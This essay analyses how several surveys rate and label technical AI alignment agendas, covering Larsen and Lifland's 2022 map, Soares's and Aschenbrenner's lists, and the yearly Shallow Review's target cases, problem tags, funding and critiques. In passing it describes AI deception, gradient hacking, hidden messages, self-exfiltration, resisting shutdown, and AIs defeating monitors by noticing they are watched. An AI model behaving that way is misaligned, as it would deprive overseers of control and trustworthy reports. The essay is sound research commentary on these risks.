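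Tripling each guess makes the product 27 times as large. None of the tripled figures is absurd, and a threefold error is easy to make when guessing whether something has a 1% or a 3% chance. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 729 even with the price per unit of risk held fixed. Linch questioned that price in a note added to *.01% Fund* on 21 September 2022, about three weeks after the map came out. He called the prices off-the-cuff and not at all robust, and worried about other people building on them. The original proposal had also said that the fund would mainly support areas other than AI safety, where targets of this kind might be less useful.

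Although 0.003% is low, even $15 million would probably have paid ten people for several years, and Lifland accepted that the odds "might be fine given the stakes". Lifland concluded only that this didn't feel like one of the most promising approaches. The calculation can't support even that conclusion, because Lifland didn't do one for any other approach. Eliciting latent knowledge would also need several things to go right: a solution has to exist, somebody has to find it, it has to survive being trained against, and the company that builds AGI has to use it. Multiplying similar guesses for those steps would also give a tiny probability.

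The 1% also makes the estimate a judgment about an organization rather than a method. Without it, the chance that process-based systems are both competitive and much better aligned is 0.3%, a hundred times higher. Other people could make the method succeed without Ought's help. For instance, OpenAI reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that supervising each step worked significantly better on math problems than supervising final answers. Ought hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would lead people to switch to process-based ones, if somebody had already worked out how. It also thought that systems that were mostly process-based would probably be good enough, but Lifland's three steps don't account for this partial success.

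### Larsen's premises and what depends on them

An appendix to the map gives Larsen's "big picture", which Larsen describes as the source of most of the map's opinions. Larsen put the existential risk from AGI at about 70%. In Larsen's view, companies had strong incentives to build AGI before anyone had solved alignment, most AI researchers didn't take the danger seriously, and only a "pivotal act" would change this. A pivotal act is an action, or many small ones together, that makes a large positive difference to the very long-term future. Larsen thought that if people could carry one out without AI, they should stop AI safety research altogether and work on the pivotal act instead, because safety research usually also helps make AI more capable.

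The alternative is to use an aligned AGI. This works only if somebody can spare the extra time and resources needed to make the AGI safe, often called the alignment tax, and whoever builds the first AGI actually spends them. Larsen gave about an 80% chance that this tax would include more than a year of additional development. In that case, a company would need a lead of over a year, or an agreement with its rivals, to have time to make its AGI safe.

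Time also matters because Larsen expected the AI safety field to keep growing exponentially until AGI arrives, so that most of its work would happen near the end. If the field doubled every two years, for example, half of all its work would happen in the last two years. Delaying AGI by a year would add a year at the field's greatest size, so Larsen usually opposed research that speeds up AI, even when it helps safety more than it speeds up AI. Larsen therefore wanted Anthropic to publish less of its interpretability research and to share its findings on how performance grows with model size only with safety researchers. Larsen thought DeepMind's technical alignment work looked promising but was negative about the company as a whole.

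Several verdicts depend on each premise:

| Premise | Verdicts that depend on it | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning scales to AGI (about 95%) | Assistance games and Aligned AI don't apply to the AI that matters | Both become much stronger candidates |
| AGI is about 10 years away | Infra-Bayesianism and agent foundations come too late | Larsen is far more hopeful about both |
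| Capabilities jump suddenly (about 70%) | Capability evaluations and Encultured's game give no useful warning | Both could help, if companies act on what they see |
| Deception is the default | OpenAI's plan and Redwood's adversarial training fail | Redwood's method might be enough; OpenAI's plan is still fragile |
| Bigger networks are harder to interpret | Circuits work doesn't scale | The main objection disappears |
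| Delay is worth more than knowledge | Anthropic publishes too much | Open publication looks better |

OpenAI's plan would still look bad if any one premise changed, because Larsen had several objections to it. Without the risk of deception, it would still be complicated and would still rely on one AI to keep another in check. His objection to infra-Bayesianism is mostly about how long it would take. Most of the premises are about AI in general rather than any one agenda, so the map's 24 rows contain far fewer than 24 separate judgments. For example, if AGI was 30 years away in 2022, Larsen was too pessimistic about most of the theory in the map.

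Larsen names two discoveries that would undermine the case for delay. One is that AGI will not come from today's methods. The other is that alignment needs a lot of "serial" thought, the kind that takes one researcher ten years and that ten researchers can't do in one. In that case, many researchers starting late couldn't make up for a few starting early, and research done in 2022 would be worth more than Larsen allowed.

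### How much a second opinion adds

Lifland's comments are the map's only internal check on this worldview. The two gave quite different numbers:

| Question | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until AGI | About 10 years | About 25–30 years, with 10–15% within 10 |
| Deep learning scales to AGI | About 95% | More than 80% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI | About 70% | About 45% |
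| Risk of a future with vast amounts of suffering | Under 1% | About 5% |

Larsen's and Lifland's verdicts differ less than one would expect from their numbers. Both commented on 12 items, and on four of them Lifland simply agreed or had a similar view. Lifland thought vast future suffering at least five times as likely as Larsen did, but was still skeptical of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing it. The gap in timelines mattered more. Lifland liked Conjecture's research on how to do alignment research somewhat better than Larsen did, and attributed this to expecting more time. For the same reason, Lifland found reading a model's written reasoning less attractive, since it looked best if something like current language models became AGI soon.

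The two gave very different numbers but reached similar verdicts, so they may not have based their verdicts on the numbers. Both had read the same arguments in the same community, and people often form a view of research before assigning probabilities to its premises.

The two have since become colleagues, both working full-time on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within about two years. Because they worked together, their current views are not independent evidence. In AXRP's episode 50 (2026), Lifland recalled that practically everyone on the team had considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, or close to it. In the 2022 map, Lifland had put the chance of AGI within ten years at only 10–15%.

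Larsen's position in the field may also have shaped the verdicts. Larsen's two opinions on the research of Wentworth, the mentor in the summer training program, are both favorable, and one of the objections to reading a model's written reasoning also comes from Wentworth. According to the *AGI Show*, a podcast, Larsen went from that training program to a research job at MIRI and then co-founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In the map, Larsen criticized MIRI for doing too little mentoring and for explaining itself in metaphors, but also accepted most of the arguments in a well-known MIRI essay on why AGI is likely to end in disaster, and praised DeepMind's researchers for engaging with MIRI's arguments. Somebody trained elsewhere, starting from different premises, might have produced a very different map from the same 24 rows, though none of this shows that a verdict is wrong.

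### Two other one-author lists

In July 2022, the month before the map, Nate Soares of MIRI published a list of this kind, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares judged every plan only by whether it deals with the "sharp left turn". He expected that AI systems would at some point become capable across many new areas very quickly, and that their good behavior would not carry over. The analogy is with human evolution, in which natural selection gave people drives that reliably led to children until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

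By Soares's count, about three approaches supported by MIRI addressed part of this problem. Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions might help if it succeeded far beyond expectations, and so might a much more ambitious kind of interpretability. Two approaches offered small safety gains. At least nine either assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it. Soares admitted that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, most of the researchers whose work passed, and that this was "no coincidence". That could mean that MIRI pays for what Soares believes in, but in any case its funding and his count reflect one opinion.

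A pass from Soares is also a weaker endorsement than praise from Larsen. Soares didn't expect natural abstractions to work, and thought that the MIRI-backed research, at its recent pace, would take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI. Soares's complaint was that so few people were attempting the problem at all.

Larsen and Soares both thought well of natural abstractions as a direction, and both doubted that interpretability as then practiced would be enough. Their agreement isn't independent, since Larsen lists Soares's post among the map's predecessors, treats the sharp left turn as a core problem, and was working with Wentworth that summer.

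Their disagreement over eliciting latent knowledge is more informative. Soares put it among the plans that assume the problem away. Larsen argued for it on the assumption that training changes a model in small steps, so that a reporter could catch each fault early. In response to much the same idea, Soares argued that an AI's biggest gains might not come from training steps, just as most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and not from genes. The AI might also start thinking in concepts the reporter can't interpret. Larsen accepted the premise behind this objection but didn't answer it in the map, so the high rating may be inconsistent with Larsen's own worldview.

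Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 list starts from nearly opposite assumptions. He considered alignment a solvable machine learning problem and expected progress to come from experiments, as it had in the rest of deep learning. He judged each line of work by whether it had a plausible path to supervising superhuman AI within about five years. He rated MIRI-style theory lowest and was also skeptical of the Alignment Research Center's turn toward mathematical proofs. He thought the closest thing to a real plan was to improve on human feedback step by step and use AI to help with both supervision and research, the approach that Larsen and Soares disliked. Even so, Aschenbrenner thought it should be a backup and found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better.

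All three lists agree that ordinary training on human feedback won't be enough for superhuman AI. Although Aschenbrenner and Larsen started from very different premises, the agreement adds little to the case for this claim, because all three authors were repeating a shared starting assumption. Aschenbrenner noted that everyone working on human feedback already accepted it, and the map reports that Jan Leike, who led that work at OpenAI, saw supervising what humans can't evaluate as the core difficulty of alignment.

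Larsen, Soares and Aschenbrenner doubted interpretability for different reasons. Larsen thought larger models would be too hard to read, and Soares thought researchers were aiming too low. Aschenbrenner compared the work to doing basic particle physics when a reactor is about to start, which is useful in the long run but too slow if AGI was close. Three separate reasons make a stronger case for doubt than a single shared one, and any of them could be wrong without affecting the other two.

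## How the yearly reviews rate agendas without ranking them

The yearly reviews contain no verdicts like Larsen's or Soares's. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* states, "We don't comment on quality." But most entries carry labels that required someone's judgment about the research, such as which problems an agenda would help to solve. A reader can easily mistake these labels for grades.

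Besides a summary, some names, a list of outputs and links to critiques, a full entry in the 2024 edition has six fields:

| Field | What the reviewers enter | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | How the work is supposed to make AI safer, often as a chain of steps | Andrew Saxe's group: study how networks learn, then "someone else uses this work to do something safety related" |
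| Target case | How hard alignment is in the worlds the agenda is meant for | Control: worst case |
| Orthodox problems | Which problems on davidad's list it could help with | Capability and safety evals: none, "a barometer for risk" |
| Broad approach | Engineering, behavioral, cognitive, or maths and philosophy | Red-teaming: behavioral |
| Estimated FTEs | A rough headcount | Formalizing the boundaries between agents and their environment: 0.5 |
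| Funding | Funders, and any sums they announced in 2023–24 | Redwood Research's control work: $6,398,000 |

Some of the theories of change are quotations from the researchers, and others are the reviewers' paraphrases. For one very large agenda, the reviewers supplied a theory they had never seen its practitioners state.

### Five criteria that nobody scored

The 2023 edition had no target cases or problem tags. It had a line of criteria from Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, meant them for organizations trying to build AGI, and they concern the organization more than its ideas. Roughly, they ask:

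- trustworthy command: whether the people in charge would make sound decisions about a dangerous system
- closure: whether the project can keep its results to itself
- operational security: whether it can stop outsiders from stealing its work
- common good: whether its leaders are committed to benefiting everyone
- alignment mindset: whether its technical leaders look hard for ways their own plan could fail

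The sixth dimension is resources, which the review put on a separate line.

The five criteria appear on one line in 53 entries, each time followed by a single question mark. Gavin Leech called this "Chekhov's evaluation", presumably after Chekhov's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. Leech deliberately left the criteria unscored to remind readers how little people in the field often know about each other. The resources line was much easier to fill in, since an outsider could often find out how much money a group had but had no comparable way to find out whether its leaders could be trusted with a dangerous AI. That line has a figure or a description in 33 of the 53 entries, from $33,200 for one researcher's project to "some large fraction of the AI industry" for ordinary training on feedback.

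The 2024 team dropped the criteria because the point had been made and 53 identical question marks didn't help anyone compare agendas. It also makes little sense to ask about the operational security of one mathematician who publishes everything. But the criteria matter a great deal for a company that trains advanced AI, and no field in the later editions replaced them, since the new fields describe the research without assessing the people who would put it into practice.

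### Ngo's grid and what the reviewers did to it

The target case and the broad approach come from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo wanted to say which research is worth doing, but thought sorting it by its effects was hopeless. For example, training on human feedback makes language models more obedient but also more capable. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and someone who thinks alignment is very hard may consider most existing work useless or harmful. Ngo instead looked for traits that tend to make research valuable, and settled on two.

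One trait is a focus on rare failures. Most machine learning research aims to improve a model's average performance, but a model that sabotages ten tasks in a million and does well on the rest still has an excellent average. The other trait is studying a model's cognition as well as its behavior. Ngo compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviorists thought only outward behavior could be studied scientifically.

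Together these give a grid, which Ngo filled with one example per cell:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Making models larger | Training on human feedback | Making models robust to adversarial inputs |
| Study of behavior | Research on how training optimizes models | Scalable oversight | Control |
| Study of cognition | Interpretability that starts from high-level concepts | Interpretability that traces a model's mechanisms | Agent foundations |

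Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of the grid and capabilities research as work near the top left, and wants more researchers to move toward the bottom right. The grid is therefore openly a ranking, though Ngo calls the exact placement of each field subjective.

The 2024 reviewers took over the columns but changed what they mean. In their version, the target case is the part of "the distribution over alignment difficulty" that an agenda aims to help with. They renamed Ngo's average case "optimistic" and defined the three cases as follows:

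- Optimistic: a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, training on human text gives it roughly human values, and its goals are short-term. Models don't develop stable inner goals of their own and can't easily deceive people on the first attempt. The frightening capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
- Pessimistic: somewhere between the other two.
- Worst case: power-seeking is common, and models can deceive without practice. They may hide messages in ordinary text, coordinate in strange ways, or manipulate their own training to protect their goals (known as gradient hacking).

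The rarity of a failure is different from the difficulty of alignment. An image classifier that misreads a doctored photograph fails rarely, which is why Ngo put adversarial robustness under worst case, but the failure doesn't involve scheming. Training on human feedback moved the other way. Ngo put it in the pessimistic column, one step beyond making models larger, but the reviewers call it optimistic because they think it depends on many things going well. Both placements are defensible, but a reader who sees that the labels come "via Ngo" would expect the reviewers' placements to match his.

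A commenter on Ngo's post objected that it isn't clear what the average is an average of, and suggested distinguishing between fragile and robust methods. A fragile method can work if developers can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but they need a robust method if they can't tolerate even one. This distinction is arguably closer to what the reviewers wanted than either version of the grid. It is also easier to apply, because reviewers can judge the method without taking a view on a dozen open questions about how AI will turn out.

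Those open questions are a problem for the reviewers' scale because they needn't all have the same kind of answer. For instance, models might write down their real reasoning and still seek power. Chain-of-thought monitoring would then be more likely to work and ordinary training on feedback less likely to, but a single label can't show which of these assumptions an agenda needs. The middle category, "pessimistic", is defined only as lying between two others, yet it is the sole label for 29 of the 56 entries in the 2024 review that have a target case. Another 12 are worst case or nearly so, 7 are optimistic, and 8 are mixed or span two cases.

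The broad approach is less contentious. Engineering means adjusting a system until its outputs improve, behavioral work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs. The reviewers added a fourth category, maths and philosophy, which supplies concepts for the other three. This moved some of agent foundations out of the corner that Ngo considered best.

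### Ambition and the chance of success

A worst-case label means that an agenda is designed for worlds in which alignment is very hard. It doesn't indicate whether the agenda would work there, though it is easy to read as praise. In 2024, the reviewers gave the label both to Steven Byrnes's project on human social instincts, which had one person working on it, and to Redwood's control work, which had about nine and was already running experiments.

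The reviews don't give the probabilities a donor would need to choose between agendas. Suppose a donor assigns probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% to the optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases. A method with a 90% chance of working in the optimistic case and none in the others has a 36% chance overall. A method that would work in all three cases, but which researchers have only a 5% chance of completing, has a 5% chance. The second might still be the better use of the next million dollars if a thousand people already work on the first and nothing else would help in the worst case.

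The reviews also have no field for how long an agenda will take. Larsen's opinion of infra-Bayesianism depended mostly on whether anyone could finish it before AGI arrived. The 2024 entry for the same agenda lists three people, a worst-case target and two problems, none of which shows how much longer the theory needs.

The label is often a guess, even as a measure of ambition. The reviewers filed research on collective intelligence, which uses AI to help people coordinate, under the optimistic case. A researcher in that area replied that the work was meant for every level of difficulty, and that coordination matters more if alignment is hard. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agents, asked the reviewers to lower the label on that work from worst case to pessimistic. Overgenerous labels like that one are probably corrected less often, because fewer people complain about them.

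### Davidad's list of problems

The problem tags come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by David Dalrymple (davidad). Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the 2025 edition's website, counts the agendas with each tag:

| | Problem | What it means | Agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value is fragile and hard to specify | A small error in stating what people want could be catastrophic | 24 |
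| 2 | Corrigibility is anti-natural | An AI with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| 3 | Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Preventing an AI catastrophe may itself take dangerous AI | 1 |
| 4 | Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | Goals learned in training may lead to different behavior in new situations | 29 |
| 5 | Instrumental convergence | Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources | 8 |
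| 6 | Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check the plans | 0 |
| 7 | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It could deceive or manipulate the people overseeing it | 26 |
| 8 | Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could exploit flaws in the programs monitoring it | 13 |
| 9 | Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | AIs may strike deals about shared goals that people can't take part in as equals | 3 |
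| 10 | Humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe | Dalrymple's example is Joseph Stalin | 3 |
| 11 | Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | A careful developer may lose the race or have its system stolen | 3 |
| 12 | A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | It could escape through hidden messages or by tricking people | 8 |
| 13 | Fair, sane pivotal processes | The transition should be fair to everyone | 4 |

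That makes 128 tags, 79 of them for problems 1, 4 and 7. Low counts for problems 3, 11 and 13 are weak evidence of neglect. These problems are largely political, and the 2024 reviewers warned that their tags would be rare and unreliable because the subject was mostly outside the review's scope. Corrigibility is clearly within scope, so its six agendas are better evidence of neglect. Missing entries also affect the counts. For example, the main 2025 post lists no problems for control, although the 2024 edition tagged it with problem 12.

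The reviewers introduced the tags as their best guess about which problems an agenda would affect "if it succeeded", which makes the tags very generous. One 2025 agenda, "data quality for alignment", aims to get cleaner and more consistent ratings from the people who judge a model's answers. Arb Research tag it with problem 7, that a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors. Better ratings would help with careless or inconsistent raters, but it is hard to see how they would help with an AI that can fool careful ones, unless success means something far beyond the agenda's current aims.

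A tag also doesn't show how much an agenda would help. In the 2024 edition, activation engineering and guaranteed-safe AI have five tags each. The theory of change for activation engineering is partly to slightly encourage the model to be nice and to add one more layer to a bundle of partial methods. Guaranteed-safe AI is a plan to let an AI act only on proposals that come with a proof of safety.

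The website calls the problems "noncanonical" and explains that they belong to one view of the field. The agendas of people who don't share this view get few tags. For iterative alignment, the 2024 entry contains only the remark that "this agenda implicitly questions this framing". The remark describes the disagreement fairly, but it means that the agenda with the most people working on it counts toward none of the 13 problems. Anyone using the tags to look for neglected problems would therefore be adopting the pessimists' view of the field.

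### Guaranteed-safe AI in the columns

Dalrymple's list was never a neutral inventory. Each problem comes with an answer from Dalrymple's own research program, Safeguarded AI, which is part of the agenda that the 2024 reviewers call guaranteed-safe AI. The answers fit together roughly like this:

1. People don't try to write down everything they value. They specify what counts as a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water.
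2. AI systems of about human ability help to build formal scientific models of the relevant parts of the world, so that people can write the specification in a language they understand and connect it to physical events.
3. A much more powerful AI, kept in a secure computing environment, searches for a plan and for a proof that the plan meets the specification. Since nobody can prove that bad luck won't cause a catastrophe, the proof puts a limit on its probability.
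4. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. People check the model and the specification, which should be far simpler than the plan.
5. Only a plan that passes leaves the box, and it has a built-in time limit, after which people can change course.

An AI system can pass every test and still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. Dalrymple offers proof as the answer to misgeneralization because a proof can cover every situation in the world model.

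The 2024 theory of change is to build a formal verification system that stands between the user and a dangerous AI and lets only provably safe actions through. The reviewers rate the target case "(nearly) worst-case", which fits because the system is meant to work even if the AI is hostile. They tag problems 1, 4, 7, 9 and 12, estimate 10–50 FTEs, and list more than $10 million in funding from the UK government, Open Philanthropy and others. They label the broad approach "cognitive", which fits less well. The reviewers note that the agenda doesn't require anyone to extract what the AI knows, and a proof can be checked without knowing how the AI found its plan.

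Dalrymple had an answer for all 13 problems. The reviewers considered four of them largely outside their scope. They credited the agenda with addressing five of the other nine and didn't explain why. Corrigibility is one of the four they left uncredited, even though the time limit is meant to deal with it.

The fields show very little about whether the plan is feasible. A commenter on Dalrymple's post doubted that it was, even in principle, because a realistic model of the world has far too many possible states for existing checking methods. Dalrymple agreed that those methods probably wouldn't scale well, but hoped that powerful AI could help find the proofs. Dalrymple still expected any limits to be valid, though they might be too loose to justify using the plan. In that case, Dalrymple argued, the plan would stay in the box and the failure wouldn't lead to runaway AI.

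This reply explains how an agenda can deserve a worst-case label and still be unlikely to succeed. If the method fails as Dalrymple expects, it fails safely but produces nothing useful. A company in that position will probably use a less safe AI instead. Dalrymple proposes to handle this problem, number 11, with global limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them. The technical agenda therefore depends on getting those limits adopted politically, which the reviews don't cover.

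### The theory that reviewers wrote for iterative alignment

For iterative alignment, the 2024 edition labels the theory of change "imputed". It consists of things that the reviewers think somebody would have to assume to expect the method to be enough:

- AI develops smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- The dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
- Training doesn't produce a system that pursues its own inner goal.
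- Models can't easily deceive people on the first attempt.
- Models learn concepts that are basically like human ones.
- They don't contain simulated characters with goals of their own.
- The feedback is noisy, but still compatible with what people really want.
- Alignment is a superficial feature of a model.
- Training for what people want also removes what they don't want.
- Perhaps a model's thoughts are partly readable.

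The remaining fields are short: optimistic case, engineering, more than 1,000 FTEs, funding from most of the industry, and no figure for the amount.

The list is useful because a method that so many people use without defending it has hidden assumptions. But a list of ten assumptions makes any plan look unlikely. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time. They aren't independent, and the method may not need all of them. The 2023 edition also included a more charitable version from Leech, which was gone by 2024. In that version, which needs far fewer assumptions, developers can see some of the ways training goes wrong and correct them, which might reduce the risk of misgeneralization a lot. Leech also admitted to not having seen any of the companies state the theory that the review attributed to them.

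The reviewers treated guaranteed-safe AI more kindly. Its theory of change describes success and mentions only one hard requirement, solving the "ontology" problem of how to connect human concepts with a formal model of the world. They could have written this one as a list of assumptions too: that people can formalize enough of the physical world, that they can define a catastrophe without leaving gaps, that an AI can find the proofs, and that governments will stop everyone else from skipping the procedure. The 2023 entry for Dalrymple's plan came closer to this, using the word "unprecedented" twice to describe the formal work required. The two 2024 entries therefore present one agenda's hopes and the other's weak points.

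### One theory for six entries

In 2025, Arb Research put one "general theory of change" above all six entries on iterative alignment. Its assumptions are almost the same as before, but it now begins with the assumption that language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI. Arb also dropped the word "imputed" and put the whole passage in quotation marks, so a reader could reasonably take it for a statement by someone who believes it.

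Each agenda has its own page on the website, and some pages share text. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025), its page on steering models while they run, have the same theory of change word for word. Both are labeled "engineering" and "average case", which had by then replaced the label "optimistic". The paper counts on the website's page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* total 43 across the six entries.

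The theory fits some of this work poorly. Researchers developed inoculation prompting because they were worried about misgeneralization, which is problem 4, but its entry has no problem tags. The entry on emergent misalignment, which covers much the same worry, is tagged with problems 4 and 7 and has a pessimistic target case.

Another of the six, on using existing models to align later ones, includes several papers on debate, a method meant for AI too capable for unaided human judges. In 2024 the reviewers labeled Google DeepMind's work on debate worst-case. In 2025 they filed the same kind of research under this entry, whose theory of change assumes that deception is hard and that alignment is superficial. The theory of change given for these debate papers therefore reflects how the reviewers grouped them more than why they were written.

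The labels also became less consistent. Cognitive work is sometimes labelled "cognitive" and sometimes "cognitivist science". Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists a broad approach but no target case, and the main post lists neither for chain-of-thought monitoring. Among interpretability methods, Arb Research r`ates reverse engineering as worst case, lie detectors as pessimistic and sparse coding as average. Sparse coding is one of the main tools for reverse engineering, so these labels probably reflect differences in how reviewers read the work as much as differences in what the researchers hope for.

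### Headcounts and money

The FTE and funding fields look the most objective. Leech suggested in 2023 that they might be a reasonable way to tell a massive lab from a lone researcher, and they roughly are. But the FTE estimates are often so wide that an agenda could double in size without leaving its range. In 2025, the estimates were 5–50 for control, 10–100 for chain-of-thought monitoring, and 2–20 in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

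Many of the funding figures are exact but measure something other than spending on the agenda. The 2024 review lists $6,398,000 for control alongside an estimate of nine people, and Leech noted the year before that the corresponding figure covered all of Redwood Research. Anthropic's entry lists $4 billion, "safety fraction unknown". The entry for assistance games lists "more than $1,500" and names four funders, although the previous year's review listed over $12 million for the Berkeley center where much of that work happens. The reviewers recorded the funding they could find in public, and the amounts funders announce have little to do with an agenda's cost.

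The number of people working on an agenda is also poor evidence of its merit. Companies would pay for training on feedback even if it did nothing for the safety of later systems, because it improves their products, while there is no market for a theory of what goals are. By the 2024 estimates, at least 20 times as many people worked on iterative alignment as on guaranteed-safe AI, which is roughly what one would expect from commercial incentives alone, whichever is more likely to work.

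### Agendas that are meant to be combined

Each entry describes one agenda on its own, but few researchers expect one method to be enough. In the 2023 editorial, Leech described the field's actual plan as combining a dozen methods that work on systems weaker than AGI, and hoping. Google DeepMind's entry on scalable oversight in that edition described its three components as necessary but probably not sufficient. Guaranteed-safe AI is closer to a complete plan, so comparing its five tags with the five for activation engineering is somewhat like comparing a whole plan with one part of a plan.

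Another safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail at the same time as the others. Suppose a company uses three safeguards, and each misses a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If each still misses 10% but half of those failures have a shared cause, such as the AI working out that it is being watched, all three miss it about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

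*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists possible failure modes and works out which apply to which alignment techniques. It does this because combining techniques adds protection only to the extent that they fail independently. Arb Research link to the paper as a critique of iterative alignment, but the argument applies to every agenda on their list.

The reviews' fields can't show this kind of dependence. The 2025 review tags both safeguards (classifiers and monitors placed around a model) and chain-of-thought monitoring with problems 7 and 12. A company choosing a second safeguard would need to know whether an AI that hides its reasoning from one would also get past the other. Two agendas with the same tag might make up for each other's weaknesses or share them. An agenda that looks weak alone could be the most valuable to add if it fails for different reasons than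 all the others.

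## Where the listed criticisms come from and how errors get corrected

The yearly reviewers link to other people's criticisms of agendas but don't rate the agendas themselves. Most entries have a line headed "Critiques" with links to posts or papers. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research searched for these using LessWrong's records of links between posts, Google Scholar's citation records, and Ahrefs, a commercial tool that finds links to a web page. They also searched by hand and went through links they had already collected, but mostly left out criticism on social networks. They call technical critiques "somewhat rare" and think their own coverage is "likely severely lacking".

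The first three methods start from a known work and find whatever refers to it, so they are effective when a critic names the target. They will probably miss someone who argues against a whole class of approaches without citing any particular paper. No search can find the objections of researchers who thought an agenda was hopeless but never wrote about it.

### Which agendas have critics

Of 55 entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, 33 name at least one critique and 22 name none. The empty ones read "none found" or "not found", except for one that reads "zoop". Sorting the entries by the lower end of their headcount estimates shows a clear difference:

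| Estimated headcount | With a critique | Without | Share with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Under 10, including "1–10" | 11 | 17 | 39% |
| No estimate | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Three of the five entries without an estimate cover work at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which hardly lacks attention.

Size isn't the whole explanation. Shard theory, which tries to explain how training gives an agent its values, had at most about ten people working on it and eight listed critics, more than any other entry. Iterative alignment had over a thousand people and six listed critiques. Natural abstractions, another small theoretical agenda, had four. Supporters and critics of both small agendas argue on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the reviewers also spend their time. Three of the five large agendas without a critique are mostly academic. The 2024 team didn't describe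 how they searched, but the pattern fits a team that found arguments mainly on the forums they read.

A survey's criticism field can be empty because nobody has a good objection, but also because there is little work to criticize or because a critique is no longer available. Alex Altair's project on the mathematics of agents had produced mostly exposition by the end of 2024, so critics had little to attack. The entry for QACI, a scheme for giving an AI a fully formal goal, once linked to a critique. A reader reported that the link no longer worked and that the critic seemed to have deleted the post, and the field now reads "none found".

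The 2024 review leaves the critique field empty for at least three agendas that Larsen had already criticized in the 2022 map. Larsen called the Center on Long-Term Risk's theoretical research "not very tractable", doubted that AGI would resemble the human brain, as Steven Byrnes's work assumes, and didn't see why causality was the best basis for theoretical work on AI incentives. The review's 2023 edition links to the map, so its authors must have known about it. Perhaps they thought a sentence or two of opinion was too thin to count as a critique, which would be a reasonable rule, but they didn't apply it to guaranteed-safe AI.

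### What the critics object to

One of the critiques listed for guaranteed-safe AI was a short remark by Adam Gleave of FAR, a research organization. Gleave was not convinced that the ambitious versions were tractable, and thought that a related paper avoided the hard parts of the problem. A reader called Satron asked the reviewers to remove the remark because Gleave gave no reasons for either opinion. The reviewers kept it, saying it came from someone contributing to the project, and added Satron's complaint in a footnote.

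Better criticism of this agenda exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the agenda's proponents, picks out two critiques as the most substantive its author knew of: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson. Both are about formal verification, the step on which the plan depends. Readers can check such arguments and proponents can answer them, which is hard to do with a remark that someone is unconvinced.

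Many of the other listed critiques are only loosely about the research. In five of the 33 entries with a critique, the reviewers label it "kinda", "indirect", "tangential", "of related ideas" or "critique of past agenda". In five more, the complaint is about an organization or how people reacted to it. For the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the critique is that various people hated SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. For Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, it is that people disliked an experiment on scheming, mostly because others had exaggerated it. Without these ten, 23 of the 55 entries (about 42%) have a critique that is clearly aimed at the work.

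Even a direct critique may have nothing to do with whether a method would scale to superhuman AI. The entry for Anthropic's work on supervising models beyond human ability lists three critiques. One is labeled "obfuscation", presumably the problem that a dishonest AI can spread a false argument over so many steps that nobody finds the flawed step. This problem gets worse as the AI gets more capable. Another critique is that the method "doesn't work right now (2022)", which is an objection to that year's models and experiments that better models could remove. The entry presents both links the same way, although only the first gives a reason to expect the method to fail later.

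Two entries on detecting deception link to an argument "contra counting arguments". According to counting arguments, training is likely to produce deceptive systems because there are many more ways to be deceptive than to be honest. Rejecting them is a reason to think deception is less likely and a detector less necessary, but it has no bearing on how well the detector works.

The review's clearest objection about scalability came from FOCAL, a lab that studies game theory for AI systems, which wrote of its own work: "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". The critiques field is empty for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which does related work on cooperation between AI systems. Anyone who rated agendas by counting critiques would therefore rate FOCAL lower for being candid.

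### Corrections to the 2022 map

Larsen and Lifland hoped people would correct their mistakes, and many did. Up to six of the map's 24 rows seem to have been added because of comments. David Krueger called the absence of academic groups "a pretty glaring oversight" and named several, including his own. The map now has rows for Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and for the causality and incentives group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Krueger had also suggested. Gleave supplied the sixth row, for FAR.

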